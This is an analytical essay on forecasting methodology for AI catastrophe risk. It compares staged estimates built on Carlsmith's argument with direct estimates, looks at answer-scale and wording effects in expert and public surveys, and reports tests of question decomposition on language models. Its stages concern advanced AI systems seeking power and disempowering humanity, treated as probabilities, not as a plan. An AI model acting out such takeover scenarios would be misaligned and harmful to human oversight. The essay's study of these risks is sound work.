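| Median of the products | 9% | 18% |

In the first example, Ann and Ben both think a catastrophe is unlikely, but Ann doubts one stage and Ben doubts the other. Taking the median at each stage discards both doubts, so the result is too high.

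Similarly, in September 2022, many superforecasters thought one stage very unlikely but disagreed about which. One gave 0.001% to the fourth stage and 100% to the third, while another gave 5% to the third and 60% to the fourth. Multiplying the medians for each stage inflated the result more than fourfold. It gave 0.9%, while the median of the individual products was about 0.2% among the 18 people who gave a number for the overall risk.

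The gap in May 2023 was about as large but ran in the opposite direction. Multiplying medians could account for all of it, as in the second example, although we can't tell from the medians alone whether it did. The people who joined after the first round may also have contributed, if they answered only some of the questions. Staging could be responsible too. To bring the product up to 1%, the medians for the last three stages would have to rise from 25%, 5% and 40% to about 42%, 8.4% and 67%. Forecasters have to suppose the most in those stages, so poor conditioning would distort the estimates most there.

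### Direct estimates from the same people

Comparing each person's overall estimate with the product of their own stage probabilities avoids the problem with medians. In its survey, Good Judgment explained the suspected bias to the superforecasters and asked whether their product differed significantly from the probability they would have given directly, and if so in which direction.

The individual probabilities that Carlsmith published allow a partial comparison between people's overall estimates and the product of their probabilities for the premises. Eighteen people gave a numerical overall estimate, but one of them had given two sets of forecasts, which Carlsmith averaged, so that person's figures cannot be compared. Among the other 17 people, the overall estimate was close to the product for 13, higher for three and lower for one.

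| Superforecaster | Product of own stages | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI expert 4 | 0.007% | 5% |
| AI expert 9 | 0.4% | 15% |
| Non-expert 1 | 2.8% | 5% |
| Non-expert 6 | 16% | 12% |

Many of the 13 forecasters whose figures matched may have multiplied their stages to get the overall figure, so the matches do not show that staging had no effect. The four differences lean the way critics of staging would expect, but four people are too few to establish a tendency. The two largest gaps are so wide that those forecasters may have had a broader event in mind, such as any catastrophe caused by AI. Even a true difference would not show which figure was the better estimate.

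Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* project, was one of an earlier group of reviewers, mostly philosophers and AI researchers. He gave the six premises probabilities of 77%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 95% and 98%. Their product is 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. He was worried about the multiple-stage fallacy, so he may have deliberately raised his overall estimate to correct for it.

### The 6% estimate for 2200

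The same superforecasters also estimated the chance that, if artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists by 2070, losing control of it will cause extinction or drastically curtail humanity's potential by 2200. Their answer was 6%, which is six times their overall estimate of 1% for Carlsmith's argument and about 30 times the product of their median estimates for its stages.

Much of the difference comes from the assumption that AGI exists. The panel gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2070, so its answers imply a 2.4% chance (0.4 × 6%) that AGI arrives by then and causes a catastrophe by 2200. This calculation also multiplies medians, so it is approximate.

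The later deadline could explain the rest. If about 40% of that 2.4% risk fell before 2070, the risk by 2070 would be about 1%, which matches the panel's other answer. This split is plausible because the panel gave AGI only a 12% chance of arriving by 2043. In most futures where AGI arrived by 2070, it would therefore have less than three decades to cause a catastrophe before that date.

The 2200 question also includes paths that skip some of the six stages, which should raise the answer further. The 1% and 6% are therefore compatible even if splitting the question into stages caused no distortion. The panel also gave an 80% chance to Carlsmith's advanced systems by 2070 but only 40% to AGI, which is harder to reconcile. Carlsmith notes that the two definitions differ enough for this to be possible, but questions whether the gap should be so large.

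### Soares and the list of things that must go right

Nate Soares, the co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reviewed the report and agreed that the risk was at least 5%, but thought that number much too low. He worked from Carlsmith's three-stage version:

| Stage | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced systems become possible by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build | 35% | 95% |
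| Unsafe ones cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
| Product | 4.6% | 77% |

Soares estimated the overall probability at more than 77%. He expected advanced systems sooner and thought governments and companies would respond badly even to clear warnings. He also doubted that many of the warnings Carlsmith hoped for would occur. To produce one, a system would have to be capable enough to do enormous damage but not capable enough to win, and Soares considered that range narrow. If he is right, Carlsmith's fourth and fifth stages are strongly linked, and a forecaster who accepts the fourth should give the fifth much more than 40%.

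He had objected to the method, saying that Carlsmith should have listed the things that must all go right for humanity to survive. Carlsmith's reworded version does not answer this, because it restates each stage as a good outcome, and any one of those outcomes is still enough to prevent the catastrophe.

A staged estimate can be high if it has few stages and high probabilities, as his own does. But Carlsmith's stages may still have influenced other people, who may have had weaker opinions before they saw them. Carlsmith responded to such criticism by saying that people who reject his total mostly disagree with his individual probabilities, and that arguing about those is more productive than arguing about the method. The range of the reviewers' answers partly supports him. The philosopher David Thorstad used the same six stages and got 0.00002%, largely because he gave the third stage 0.1%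 and the fifth 0.5%.

### Lifland and the many developers

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, thought the wording of the stages would lead readers to underestimate the risk. The stages are framed around whether a catastrophe will happen, so readers tend to picture one or a few AI systems and consider whether they will take over. Lifland preferred to ask how humanity could reach a stable position in which no developer anywhere will release a system that takes over. He compared this with board games, where players often aim for a strong position instead of only trying not to lose.

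The two questions should give consistent answers, but the second makes it harder to forget how many developers there are. Suppose ten companies each have an independent 5% chance of releasing a system that takes over. Someone who thinks about one company will have 5% in mind, but the chance that at least one of the ten releases such a system is about 40%. Lifland argued that the number of developers can justify very high probabilities for some stages, and that readers avoid such probabilities because they seem overconfident.

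Carlsmith replied that asking how humanity reaches a good future is too broad for his purposes, because it includes human misuse of AI, disasters unrelated to AI and mediocre futures. Lifland accepted that some of these were outside the report's scope, but still thought it important to ask which situations would be stable enough to prevent a catastrophe.

His own stage probabilities were 65%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 80% and 95%, which multiply to 30%. He gave 35–40% to an existential catastrophe caused by AI through any path, including those outside the six stages. The omitted paths therefore raised his estimate by between a sixth and a third.

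### Bates's 1.6%

The health economist Alex Bates argued that multiplying single best guesses makes the risk look too large, whereas Soares and Lifland thought Carlsmith's method made it look too small. Bates made the argument in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a 2022 contest that the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund, ran to test its views on AI. Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, using stages adapted from Carlsmith's. The questions were conditional on somebody inventing AGI and had no 2070 deadline.

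The survey also asked for a direct estimate of the chance that an out-of-control AGI causes a catastrophe:

| Respondents | Average direct estimate | Product of average stage probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| All 42 | 23.2% | 18.7% |
| 14 self-described experts | 39.1% | 29.6% |

In both rows the staged figure is about a fifth to a quarter lower. This is modest evidence that splitting the question into stages lowers estimates of AI risk, and it comes from more people than the superforecasters' individual answers do. But a product of averages has the same weakness as a product of medians. If some respondents gave high answers throughout and others gave low ones, the average of their individual products would be higher than 18.7%, and the gap would shrink or disappear. Bates also acknowledges that respondents interpreted some of the questions differently.

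Bates ran 5,000 simulations to see how much the disagreement between respondents mattered. Each simulation picked one person's answer at random for each of the six stages and multiplied the answers together. About half of the results were below 3%, while around 5% were 50% or higher. The geometric mean of all the results was 1.6%, which Bates gives as the best estimate of the risk.

The results are lopsided because one low probability makes the whole product small, and no high probability can make up for it. Four stages at 60%, one at 10% and one at 100% multiply to 1.3%, the same as without the stage at 100%. Bates concludes that the risk is probably low, though there is some chance that it is very high.

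The 1.6% figure is a doubtful basis for decisions. Suppose two worlds are equally likely, one with a 0.1% risk of catastrophe and the other with a 40% risk. The overall risk is the ordinary average, 20%. The geometric mean is 2%, and someone who offered bets at those odds would expect to lose money. Bates recognises that the ordinary average is higher than 1.6%, at perhaps 15%, but prefers to emphasise the whole distribution. That average is close to the estimates the essay set out to correct. Learning that the risk is probably either very low or very high may change how people should prepare, but it does not make a catastrophe less likely overall.

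The geometric mean is also sensitive to a few very low answers. If nine people give a stage 60% and one gives it 0.1%, the ordinary average is 54% and the geometric mean is 32%. This can happen at each of the six stages.

Bates considers ignoring correlation between the stages a major weakness, because choosing each answer separately can combine an optimist's view of one stage with a pessimist's view of the next. Suppose an optimist gives each of two stages 10% and a pessimist gives each 90%. Mixing their answers lowers the average product from 41% to 25% but leaves the geometric mean at 9%. Ignoring correlation can therefore distort the ordinary average and the share of low-risk worlds, but it does not explain why Bates's headline figure is so low.

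Bates also tested a four-stage version that merged some of the original stages. Very low results became less common, but the geometric mean hardly changed. This is mathematically expected if each person's merged answer is the product of their original answers. The test therefore doesn't show how people would have answered if Bates had asked them about four stages from the start.

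## Effects of answer scale and question wording

The answer format can change an estimate of AI risk far more than narrative detail or step decomposition appears to. In the studies that asked for probabilities, takeover arguments raised average estimates by about 1 to 7 percentage points, and Bates's respondents gave staged estimates about a fifth to a quarter lower than their direct ones. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public to answer as "1 in X" instead of as a percentage, their median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI fell by a factor of 600,000.

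### Percentages and "1 in X"

Alongside its 2022 tournament, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates, who answered in percentages. In a follow-up survey of the same group, participants first saw ten examples of known probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for being killed by lightning in one's lifetime, and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president. They then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

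| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", after examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

AI's share of the total risk hardly changed. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the first survey and 50% in the second. People seem to have had a fairly stable view of how AI compares with other dangers, but not of how large any of the dangers are. The 2% figure would make AI extinction 6,000 times as likely as a participant's own death by lightning, while the figure of 1 in 30 million would make it 100 times less likely. Many participants may have believed neither figure and simply meant "very unlikely".

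The follow-up changed both the scale and the examples, so it doesn't show which of them lowered the answers. The scale could matter because people rarely write percentages below 1%, but can easily add another zero to the X in "1 in X". People also usually see percentages in forecasts of fairly likely events, such as election results, and "1 in X" odds for lotteries. Rethink Priorities (2024) describes an earlier American survey in which the most common answer for the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1%, although the median was about 15%. This fits the idea that many people treat 1% as the lowest available answer.

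The examples could matter because they give people something to compare with extinction. This may help someone who has no feeling for the difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million. But a list with several very rare events may also suggest that the right answer is very small. To separate the two causes, researchers would need all four combinations:

| | No examples | Examples of rare events |
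|---|---|---|
| Percentage | The institute's first survey | Missing |
| "1 in X" | Missing | The institute's follow-up |

Researchers could show another group only common events, such as the 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five on a die. If this group gave much higher answers than people who saw the lightning and president examples, the choice of examples would explain at least part of the difference.

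An employee of the institute, speaking personally, thought that the format probably affected the tournament's participants less than it affected the public. Most of the experts had already thought carefully about the risks, and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) also suggests that expertise and quantitative training might reduce the effect. It adds that AI researchers who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers, and so seem unlikely to switch to radically lower ones.

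These are reasonable expectations, but an effect a thousand times smaller would still divide the tournament experts' 3% by 600, giving 1 in 20,000. The superforecasters, at least, did not treat 1% as a minimum, since their highest estimate of AI extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times their lowest nonzero estimate. Nearly all the AI experts gave answers above 1 in 1,000, which could reflect their beliefs or the scale. The institute's *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* lists better methods for low-probability forecasts as a research aim, but the institute does not appear to have published a repeat of the experiment with experts.

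The answer scale can also produce what appears to be an effect of splitting a question into stages. A forecaster who never writes a percentage below 1% can't give a lower direct estimate, but she can reach 0.01% by giving each of four stages 10%. Her staged estimate would be a hundred times lower than a direct estimate of 1%, even if splitting the question had not changed her beliefs.

### The pull towards equal shares

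The number of options in a question can affect the answers too. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found that people's probabilities lean towards an equal split across the events a question lists. This is called partition dependence because the answers depend on how the question divides the possibilities. Fox and Clemen suggest that people start by giving every option the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know.

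*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* describes a model that adds together a person's support for an event and a term for this equal starting point. A simple version is:

estimate = (1 − λ) × p + λ × 1/n

Here p is the probability a person would give on her evidence alone, n is the number of options, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the pull. If one outcome covers several options, it gets several of the equal shares. Suppose a forecaster's evidence supports a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe, and λ is 0.2:

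| Options in the question | Equal share for catastrophe | Her estimate for catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, or no catastrophe | 1/2 | 14% |
| Catastrophe, or one of three better outcomes | 1/4 | 9% |
| One of three kinds of catastrophe, or no catastrophe | 3/4 | 19% in total |

Support theory also predicts that splitting catastrophe into kinds will raise the total, because each description brings evidence to mind. But partition dependence can occur even when the options give people no new information. Psychologists have produced it by rewording a question about the weather. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two options, while "Which day next week will be hottest?" suggests seven. If nothing distinguishes the days, the correct answer for Sunday is 1/7, or 14%. With λ at 0.2, the formula gives 21% for the yes-or-no version and 14% for the seven-day version.

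With two options, the partition-dependence formula is the same as the noise model's, with λ equal to 2d. A pull towards 50% on a yes-or-no question could therefore come from either random error or partition dependence. Changing the number of options could help distinguish them, because the noise model has no term for that number.

*Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting* (2025) proposes another explanation, that people like to remain noncommittal. In this model, a person gives up some closeness to her underlying probabilities to report more even ones. The preference for evenness would then affect what people report more than what they believe, and a researcher could in principle recover the underlying probabilities from the reported ones.

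Partition dependence doesn't explain why the "1 in X" scale produced such low answers, because participants judged the same two outcomes, extinction and no extinction, on both scales.

### Three scenarios for 2030

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began regularly surveying a panel of 339 AI experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a question with three detailed scenarios of what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate one, it is an effective collaborator that can take on almost any freelance software job of up to five days. In the rapid one, it can write a prize-winning novel and compress years of research into days, weeks or months.

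Critics objected that even the slow scenario involves a lot of progress. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can unload a dishwasher in some homes. The question had no option for less progress than this, and respondents may have taken the label "slow" to mean the least progress anyone should expect. A co-author replied that respondents had to choose the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower. The co-author also said that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario, and that other questions in the survey covered a wider range of outcomes.

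A more serious criticism was that Murphy and colleagues had reported forecasts of vote shares as probabilities. They first wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress, but they had asked the panel "what percent of LEAP panelists" would choose each scenario in 2030. A forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean that she has a 55% chance of winning.

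Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. The average share she expects is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%, or 26%. If she reports the most likely share instead, she will answer 10%. If she misreads the question as one about the chance of rapid progress, she will answer 20%. At least one superforecaster who took part later said he had misread it, and nobody knows how many others did.

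The institute corrected its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. In the corrected version, the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" and 28% to choose "slow". The authors defended asking about the panel's vote, arguing that it will give them a result to score the forecasts against, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been. One of them also argued that the error had little effect on the report's main findings because each rested on several pieces of evidence.

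In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) used nearly the same scenarios in a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. They asked respondents for the probability that each scenario would be an expert panel's most common choice.

| Respondents | What they estimated | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2025 panel | Share of the panel's votes | 28% | 49% | 23% |
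| Economists, 2025–26 | Probability of being the most common choice | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Superforecasters, 2025–26 | Probability of being the most common choice | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| Public, 2025–26 | Probability of being the most common choice | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

The new wording could explain some of the fall in the figure for rapid progress. In the invented example, the expert would give "rapid" a 20% chance of being the most common choice but expect it to get 26% of the votes. The wording less easily explains the higher figures for slow progress. The respondents and dates also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the wording, although Murphy and colleagues had found little difference between economists and other experts.

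The confusion affects estimates of catastrophe less than switching from percentages to "1 in X" does. The institute's 2026 panel put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress. If the risk under moderate progress were 5%, the weighted average would be 5.3% using the 2025 vote shares and 4.5% using the economists' probabilities.

### Tasks, occupations and extinction

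In its autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, AI Impacts often gave randomly chosen groups different versions of a question, which makes the effects of wording easier to see. AI has advanced so much since then that the dates the respondents forecast are mainly of historical interest.

Some participants estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. This 69-year gap is odd, because an occupation seems to be just a collection of tasks. Grace and colleagues also report gaps of more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

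The researchers do not know the cause. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that scientific work would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, people had considered four specific ones, including surgeon and truck driver, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable. Thinking about these cases may have brought obstacles to mind. Some people may also have estimated when employers would actually replace workers, although the question was only about when this would be feasible.

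The form of the answer mattered too. Some participants gave the probability that machines would be able to do every task by certain years, and others gave the year by which that probability would reach certain levels. The probability reached 50% after 34 years in the first group's answers and after 17 years in the second's. Such differences can carry over into a staged estimate. A forecaster who used the researchers' dates to estimate the probability of Carlsmith's first stage, advanced AI systems by 2070, would start above 50% with the question about tasks and below 50% with the one about occupations.

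Each participant also answered one of three questions about the probability of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment":

| Cause and deadline in the question | People | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

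The median probability of extinction was 10% when the question specified losing control of AI and 5% when it asked about AI advances in general, the same as in the 2022 survey. Losing control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so its probability should not be higher. This resembles the forecasters' answers about the invasion of Poland, where naming a cause raised the estimate for a narrower event. However, some researchers may have read the question about losing control as assuming that humans could not control AI, which would make a higher answer reasonable.

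The doubled median exaggerates the difference. Many people answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. The means differed by only 3.2 percentage points, but that is about 2.7 times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Adding the 100-year deadline left the median unchanged and lowered the mean by 1.8 points, which could easily be due to chance. Either the researchers expected most of the risk to fall within a century, or they paid little attention to the deadline.

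The survey also contains a possible case of partition dependence. All participants were asked to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at every task, and to divide 100% among several long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for the "extremely bad" category, which had human extinction as its example, was 9%, well below the 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances. The "extremely bad" category is broader, so its mean should probably have been higher. A pull towards an equal share for each of several outcomes, instead of towards 50%, could explain why it was lower. But the medians were both 5%, and the questions differed in other ways.

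Later surveys have reused some of these questions without repeating the comparisons. Kauk's 2026 survey of language models, for example, used only the no-deadline question about future AI advances. A co-author of the 2025 panel report said the institute was testing question framing in the panel's surveys and would publish more about those tests.

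## Whether decomposition makes forecasts more accurate

Splitting a question into parts can make the answer more accurate, but mainly when people know more about the parts than about the whole. Researchers have tested this on general-knowledge questions, short-range forecasts and invented problems, but not on catastrophes.

### Estimates of quantities

To estimate how many cups of coffee Italians drink in a year, a person can guess the total or multiply Italy's population by the daily cups per person and by 365. *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon, 1975) found signs that people may be more accurate when they supply the parts and a computer combines them than when they do both in their heads.

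MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, expected that estimating a quantity's parts and multiplying them would help only when the quantity was extreme and people were very uncertain about it. They reanalysed two earlier studies and found that decomposition improved accuracy on nine such problems but not on six others. They then collected 1,078 estimates from 280 people on ten new problems, and decomposition again helped with extreme and uncertain quantities.

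A simple calculation suggests why the benefit of decomposition depends on how uncertain a person is about the total. Suppose her estimates of three parts are each typically wrong by a factor of 2, and the errors are independent. Some overestimates will cancel underestimates, so the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about 3.3. This is an improvement if her direct guess would be wrong by a factor of 10, but not if it would be wrong by only a factor of 2.

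AI catastrophe seems to meet both conditions, since its probability is very uncertain and may be very small. But splitting is less promising for stage probabilities than for quantities. A guess at Italy's population can be too high or too low by the same factor, whereas a forecaster can't overestimate a stage by much if its true probability is 95%. Errors on likely stages therefore tend to lower the product instead of cancelling out. People also know roughly how many Italians there are, but have no comparable knowledge of how often powerful AI systems act against their developers. And to estimate the later stages, forecasters have to suppose that a series of unprecedented events has already happened, which estimating coffee consumption doesn't require.

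### How errors in the parts affect the whole

In *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988) derived a formula for calculating the random error in a decomposed estimate from the characteristics of its component judgments. They compared this error with that of a direct estimate.

The effect is easiest to see when a forecaster splits a question into two cases. To estimate the chance that a law passes, she could consider what happens if the government wins the next election and what happens if it loses:

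P(law) = P(win) × P(law|win) + P(loss) × P(law|loss)

Suppose her judgments are right on average but typically vary by 10 percentage points, whether she judges the law directly or one of the parts. The government has a 50% chance of winning the election. If the law has a 60% chance after a win and 40% after a loss, her combined estimate will vary by only about 7.5 points, because the errors partly cancel. If the chances are 90% and 10%, it will vary by about 11 points, because an error about the election matters much more. Splitting can make an estimate more or less reliable, depending on the event she splits by.

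Kleinmuntz and colleagues (1996), in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, tested this method in two experiments. Graduate business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions directly and by way of a related event, and the researchers repeated the questionnaire to measure consistency. The split answers were more consistent and more accurate. This is the best direct evidence that splitting can improve probability judgments, but the students averaged over cases rather than multiplying a chain of stages.

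Multiplying stage probabilities increases the relative size of random error. Six stages at 60% multiply to 4.7%. If each judgment varies independently by 10 points, or 17% of the stage's probability, the product varies by about 2 points, or more than 40% of the estimate. The same error matters more at an unlikely stage, where 10 points can double a 10% probability or reduce it to zero. A consistent forecaster may still be wrong, because a pull towards 50% or a failure to condition each stage on the earlier ones would affect her answer every time.

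Forecasting tournaments provide some evidence from real events. Tetlock advises forecasters to break hard questions into manageable ones, but data from his Good Judgment Project more clearly support the use of comparison classes, which means checking how often similar events have happened. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, reports that trained forecasters labelled their explanations with the principles they had used, and only the use of comparison classes was significantly associated with accuracy. This correlation doesn't prove that comparison classes caused the better forecasts. The questions also concerned events less than a year away, and the organisers chose them so that reasonable answers would lie between 10% and 90%.

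### Tests on language models

With language models, researchers can test splitting on many more questions. They can also ask a model about the whole and each part in separate conversations, so that no answer influences another. Carlsmith couldn't do this when he checked his own estimate, because he remembered his earlier numbers.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, did this with seven leading models. In one problem, three sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and one of them, the Gazette, may be careful or careless. The model estimates the chance of closure directly. It also estimates how likely the Gazette is to be careful, and how likely closure is in each case. The correct answers to these last questions are 25.8%, 11.4% and 37.4%, which give the correct answer for the whole:

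0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 ≈ 0.307

The table shows the results for 130 comparisons per model. Errors are in log-odds, where an error of 0.4 near 50% is about 10 percentage points.

| Model | Average error, direct | Average error, split | Split answer closer to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.34 | 0.33 | 47% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.37 | 0.44 | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 43% |
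| GLM 5.3 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 39% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 47% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 44% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.73 | 0.66 | 49% |

For every model, splitting the question into steps beat the direct answer less than half the time, and it lowered the average error for only three models. The two answers were often very close. GPT-6.1 Sol's were within 0.1 log-odds of each other in 94 of the 130 comparisons, so neither could be much more accurate than the other.

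When a model's direct and split answers were more than 0.5 log-odds apart, the better method depended on the model. The split answer was closer to the truth in 64% of these cases for Gemini 3.8 Flash but 28% for Claude Haiku 5.5. A large gap was also a useful warning, because the average error of direct answers was two to five times as large when the split answer was far away as when it was close. Part of this increase is unavoidable, since two different answers to one question can't both be right.

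Potash used only problems with true probabilities between 10% and 90%, and the models averaged over cases. The results therefore can't show what happens when a forecaster multiplies the probabilities of many stages to estimate a small risk.

In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave four models 100 questions about events in late 2024, after the models' training data ended. Each model answered with a plain prompt and with 37 others, some of which told it to split the question by time or into component events. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

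| Instruction in the prompt | Change in Brier score | Average distance of forecasts from 50% (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain prompt) | – | 13.4 |
| Think in frequencies | −0.014 | 15.2 |
| Start from the base rate | −0.011 | 15.9 |
| Split by time | −0.008 | 16.2 |
| Split into events | +0.007 | 16.7 |
| Make a Fermi estimate | +0.008 | 17.2 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | 19.9 |

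None of the three prompts that told the models to split a question into parts had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. The prompts about frequencies and base rates (how often similar events have happened in the past) helped slightly, but only in the simpler of two analyses. Telling the models to use Bayesian reasoning made their forecasts more extreme and clearly less accurate.

In a second study, which added two models trained to reason at length, Schoenegger and colleagues tried a prompt that superforecasters had written. Models given this prompt had to think of two or three related statements, estimate how likely the event would be if each were true, and then give a final answer. The prompt also made the forecasts worse, by 0.023.

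The splitting prompts did not noticeably lower the forecasts, although the multiple-stage fallacy might lead one to expect that they would. The average forecast was 45.3% with the plain prompt, 43.7% when the models split the question by time, and 46.0% when they split it into events. But each model chose how to combine the parts, so it could ignore the product of its probabilities if that seemed too low.

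Models are imperfect substitutes for people in such tests. Those in the 2025 study are well out of date, and their average Brier scores of about 0.21 to 0.23 were only slightly better than those from always answering 50%. Newer models often work through a problem before they answer, so their "direct" answers may already involve splitting. Potash found that the average answer took between about 400 and 16,900 reasoning tokens, which are short pieces of text. The models also erred in different directions. On problems where several claims all had to be true, Claude Haiku 5.5's direct answers tended to be higher than its split answers, much like those of people who overestimate conjunctions, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's tended to be lower. A method that corrects one model's errors could therefore make another's worse, and neither result would show how the method affects people's estimates.

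### A ten-step forecast for 2043

Some multi-step forecasts about AI are old enough to compare with events. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders estimated the chance that, by 2043, AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They multiplied the probabilities of ten steps, each conditional on the earlier ones, and got 0.4%.

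| Step | Probability given in 2023 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | Unsettled, but AI has advanced faster than most forecasters expected |
| AI systems learn faster than humans | 40% | Unsettled |
| Human-equivalent work costs under $25 an hour | 16% | True of many written tasks, but not of all work |
| Companies mass-produce cheap, capable robots | 60% | Not yet |
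| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | Growing, but the amount needed is uncertain |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | No derailment so far |
| AI-caused delays do not derail it | 90% | No derailment so far |
| Wars do not derail it | 70% | No derailment so far |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | No derailment so far |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% | No derailment so far |

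The forecast can't be scored until 2043, unless AI reaches the threshold earlier, but its 16% estimate for cost already looks too low. Potash paid about $4 for GPT-6.1 Sol to answer 1,590 probability questions, and about $70 for Grok 4.7, the most expensive model in the study. A person taking two minutes per question would need 53 hours, or $1,325 at $25 an hour. This is one narrow kind of work, and a system that could do nearly everything might need far more computing power, but 16% still seems too low.

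Raising that one number from 16% to 80% lifts the product only from 0.4% to 2%. Even if the three steps concerning algorithms, learning and cost were certain, the product would still be about 10%. Someone who thinks the forecast was badly wrong must therefore also disagree with Allyn-Feuer and Sanders about robots, chips or derailment.

An AI that could do research cheaply might help engineers design robots and chip factories, which is a reason to raise those probabilities too. Faster progress would also make delays less important. A war that delayed AI by five years would prevent success by 2043 if AI would otherwise have reached the threshold in 2041, but not if it would have done so in 2033. The five derailment steps have a combined probability of only 38%, so revising them could raise the overall estimate considerably. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did condition each step on the earlier ones,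 but in 2023 they had to imagine rapid progress that people can now observe.

Regulation has so far largely allowed AI development to continue. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes rules in the European Union, California and New York that mainly require developers to assess serious risks or publish their safety plans. Future laws could be much stricter, so three years without a derailment are weak evidence that none will occur in the next seventeen.

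The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report gave AGI a 12% chance of arriving by 2043, about 30 times the ten-step estimate. They may have had a less demanding definition of AGI in mind, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of splitting the forecast into steps. A low probability of transformative AI doesn't imply an equally low probability of catastrophe. An AI that costs $1,000 an hour and has no robots would fail two of the ten steps, but it might still be able to design a virus.

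### Stepwise models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Researchers also use staged estimates to study how AI affects cybercrime, where past attacks provide some data. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates expected yearly damage by multiplying the number of attackers, each attacker's attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. For example, if 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed and each success costs $200,000, the expected damage is $20 million a year.

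The chance that an attack succeeds is itself estimated in stages. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of attacks ranging from amateur phishing to state espionage. They took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue that sorts attackers' methods under 14 objectives, such as getting into a network, moving through it and stealing data. In each model, the attacker must succeed at every included step.

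Nine cybersecurity experts were asked how AI would change the numbers in one model, which described a ransomware attack on a small company. They had to imagine that criminals had an AI able to solve a particular hacking task and all easier ones. Each expert had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, which meant 50 estimates per round.

The researchers followed the IDEA protocol, whose name stands for "Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate". It works as follows:

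1. Each expert studies the question alone and gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a percentage for how confident they are that the truth lies between them.
2. The experts compare their answers and reasons. In this study, superforecasters led the discussion.
3. Each expert privately makes a second set of estimates.
4. The researchers combine the second set.

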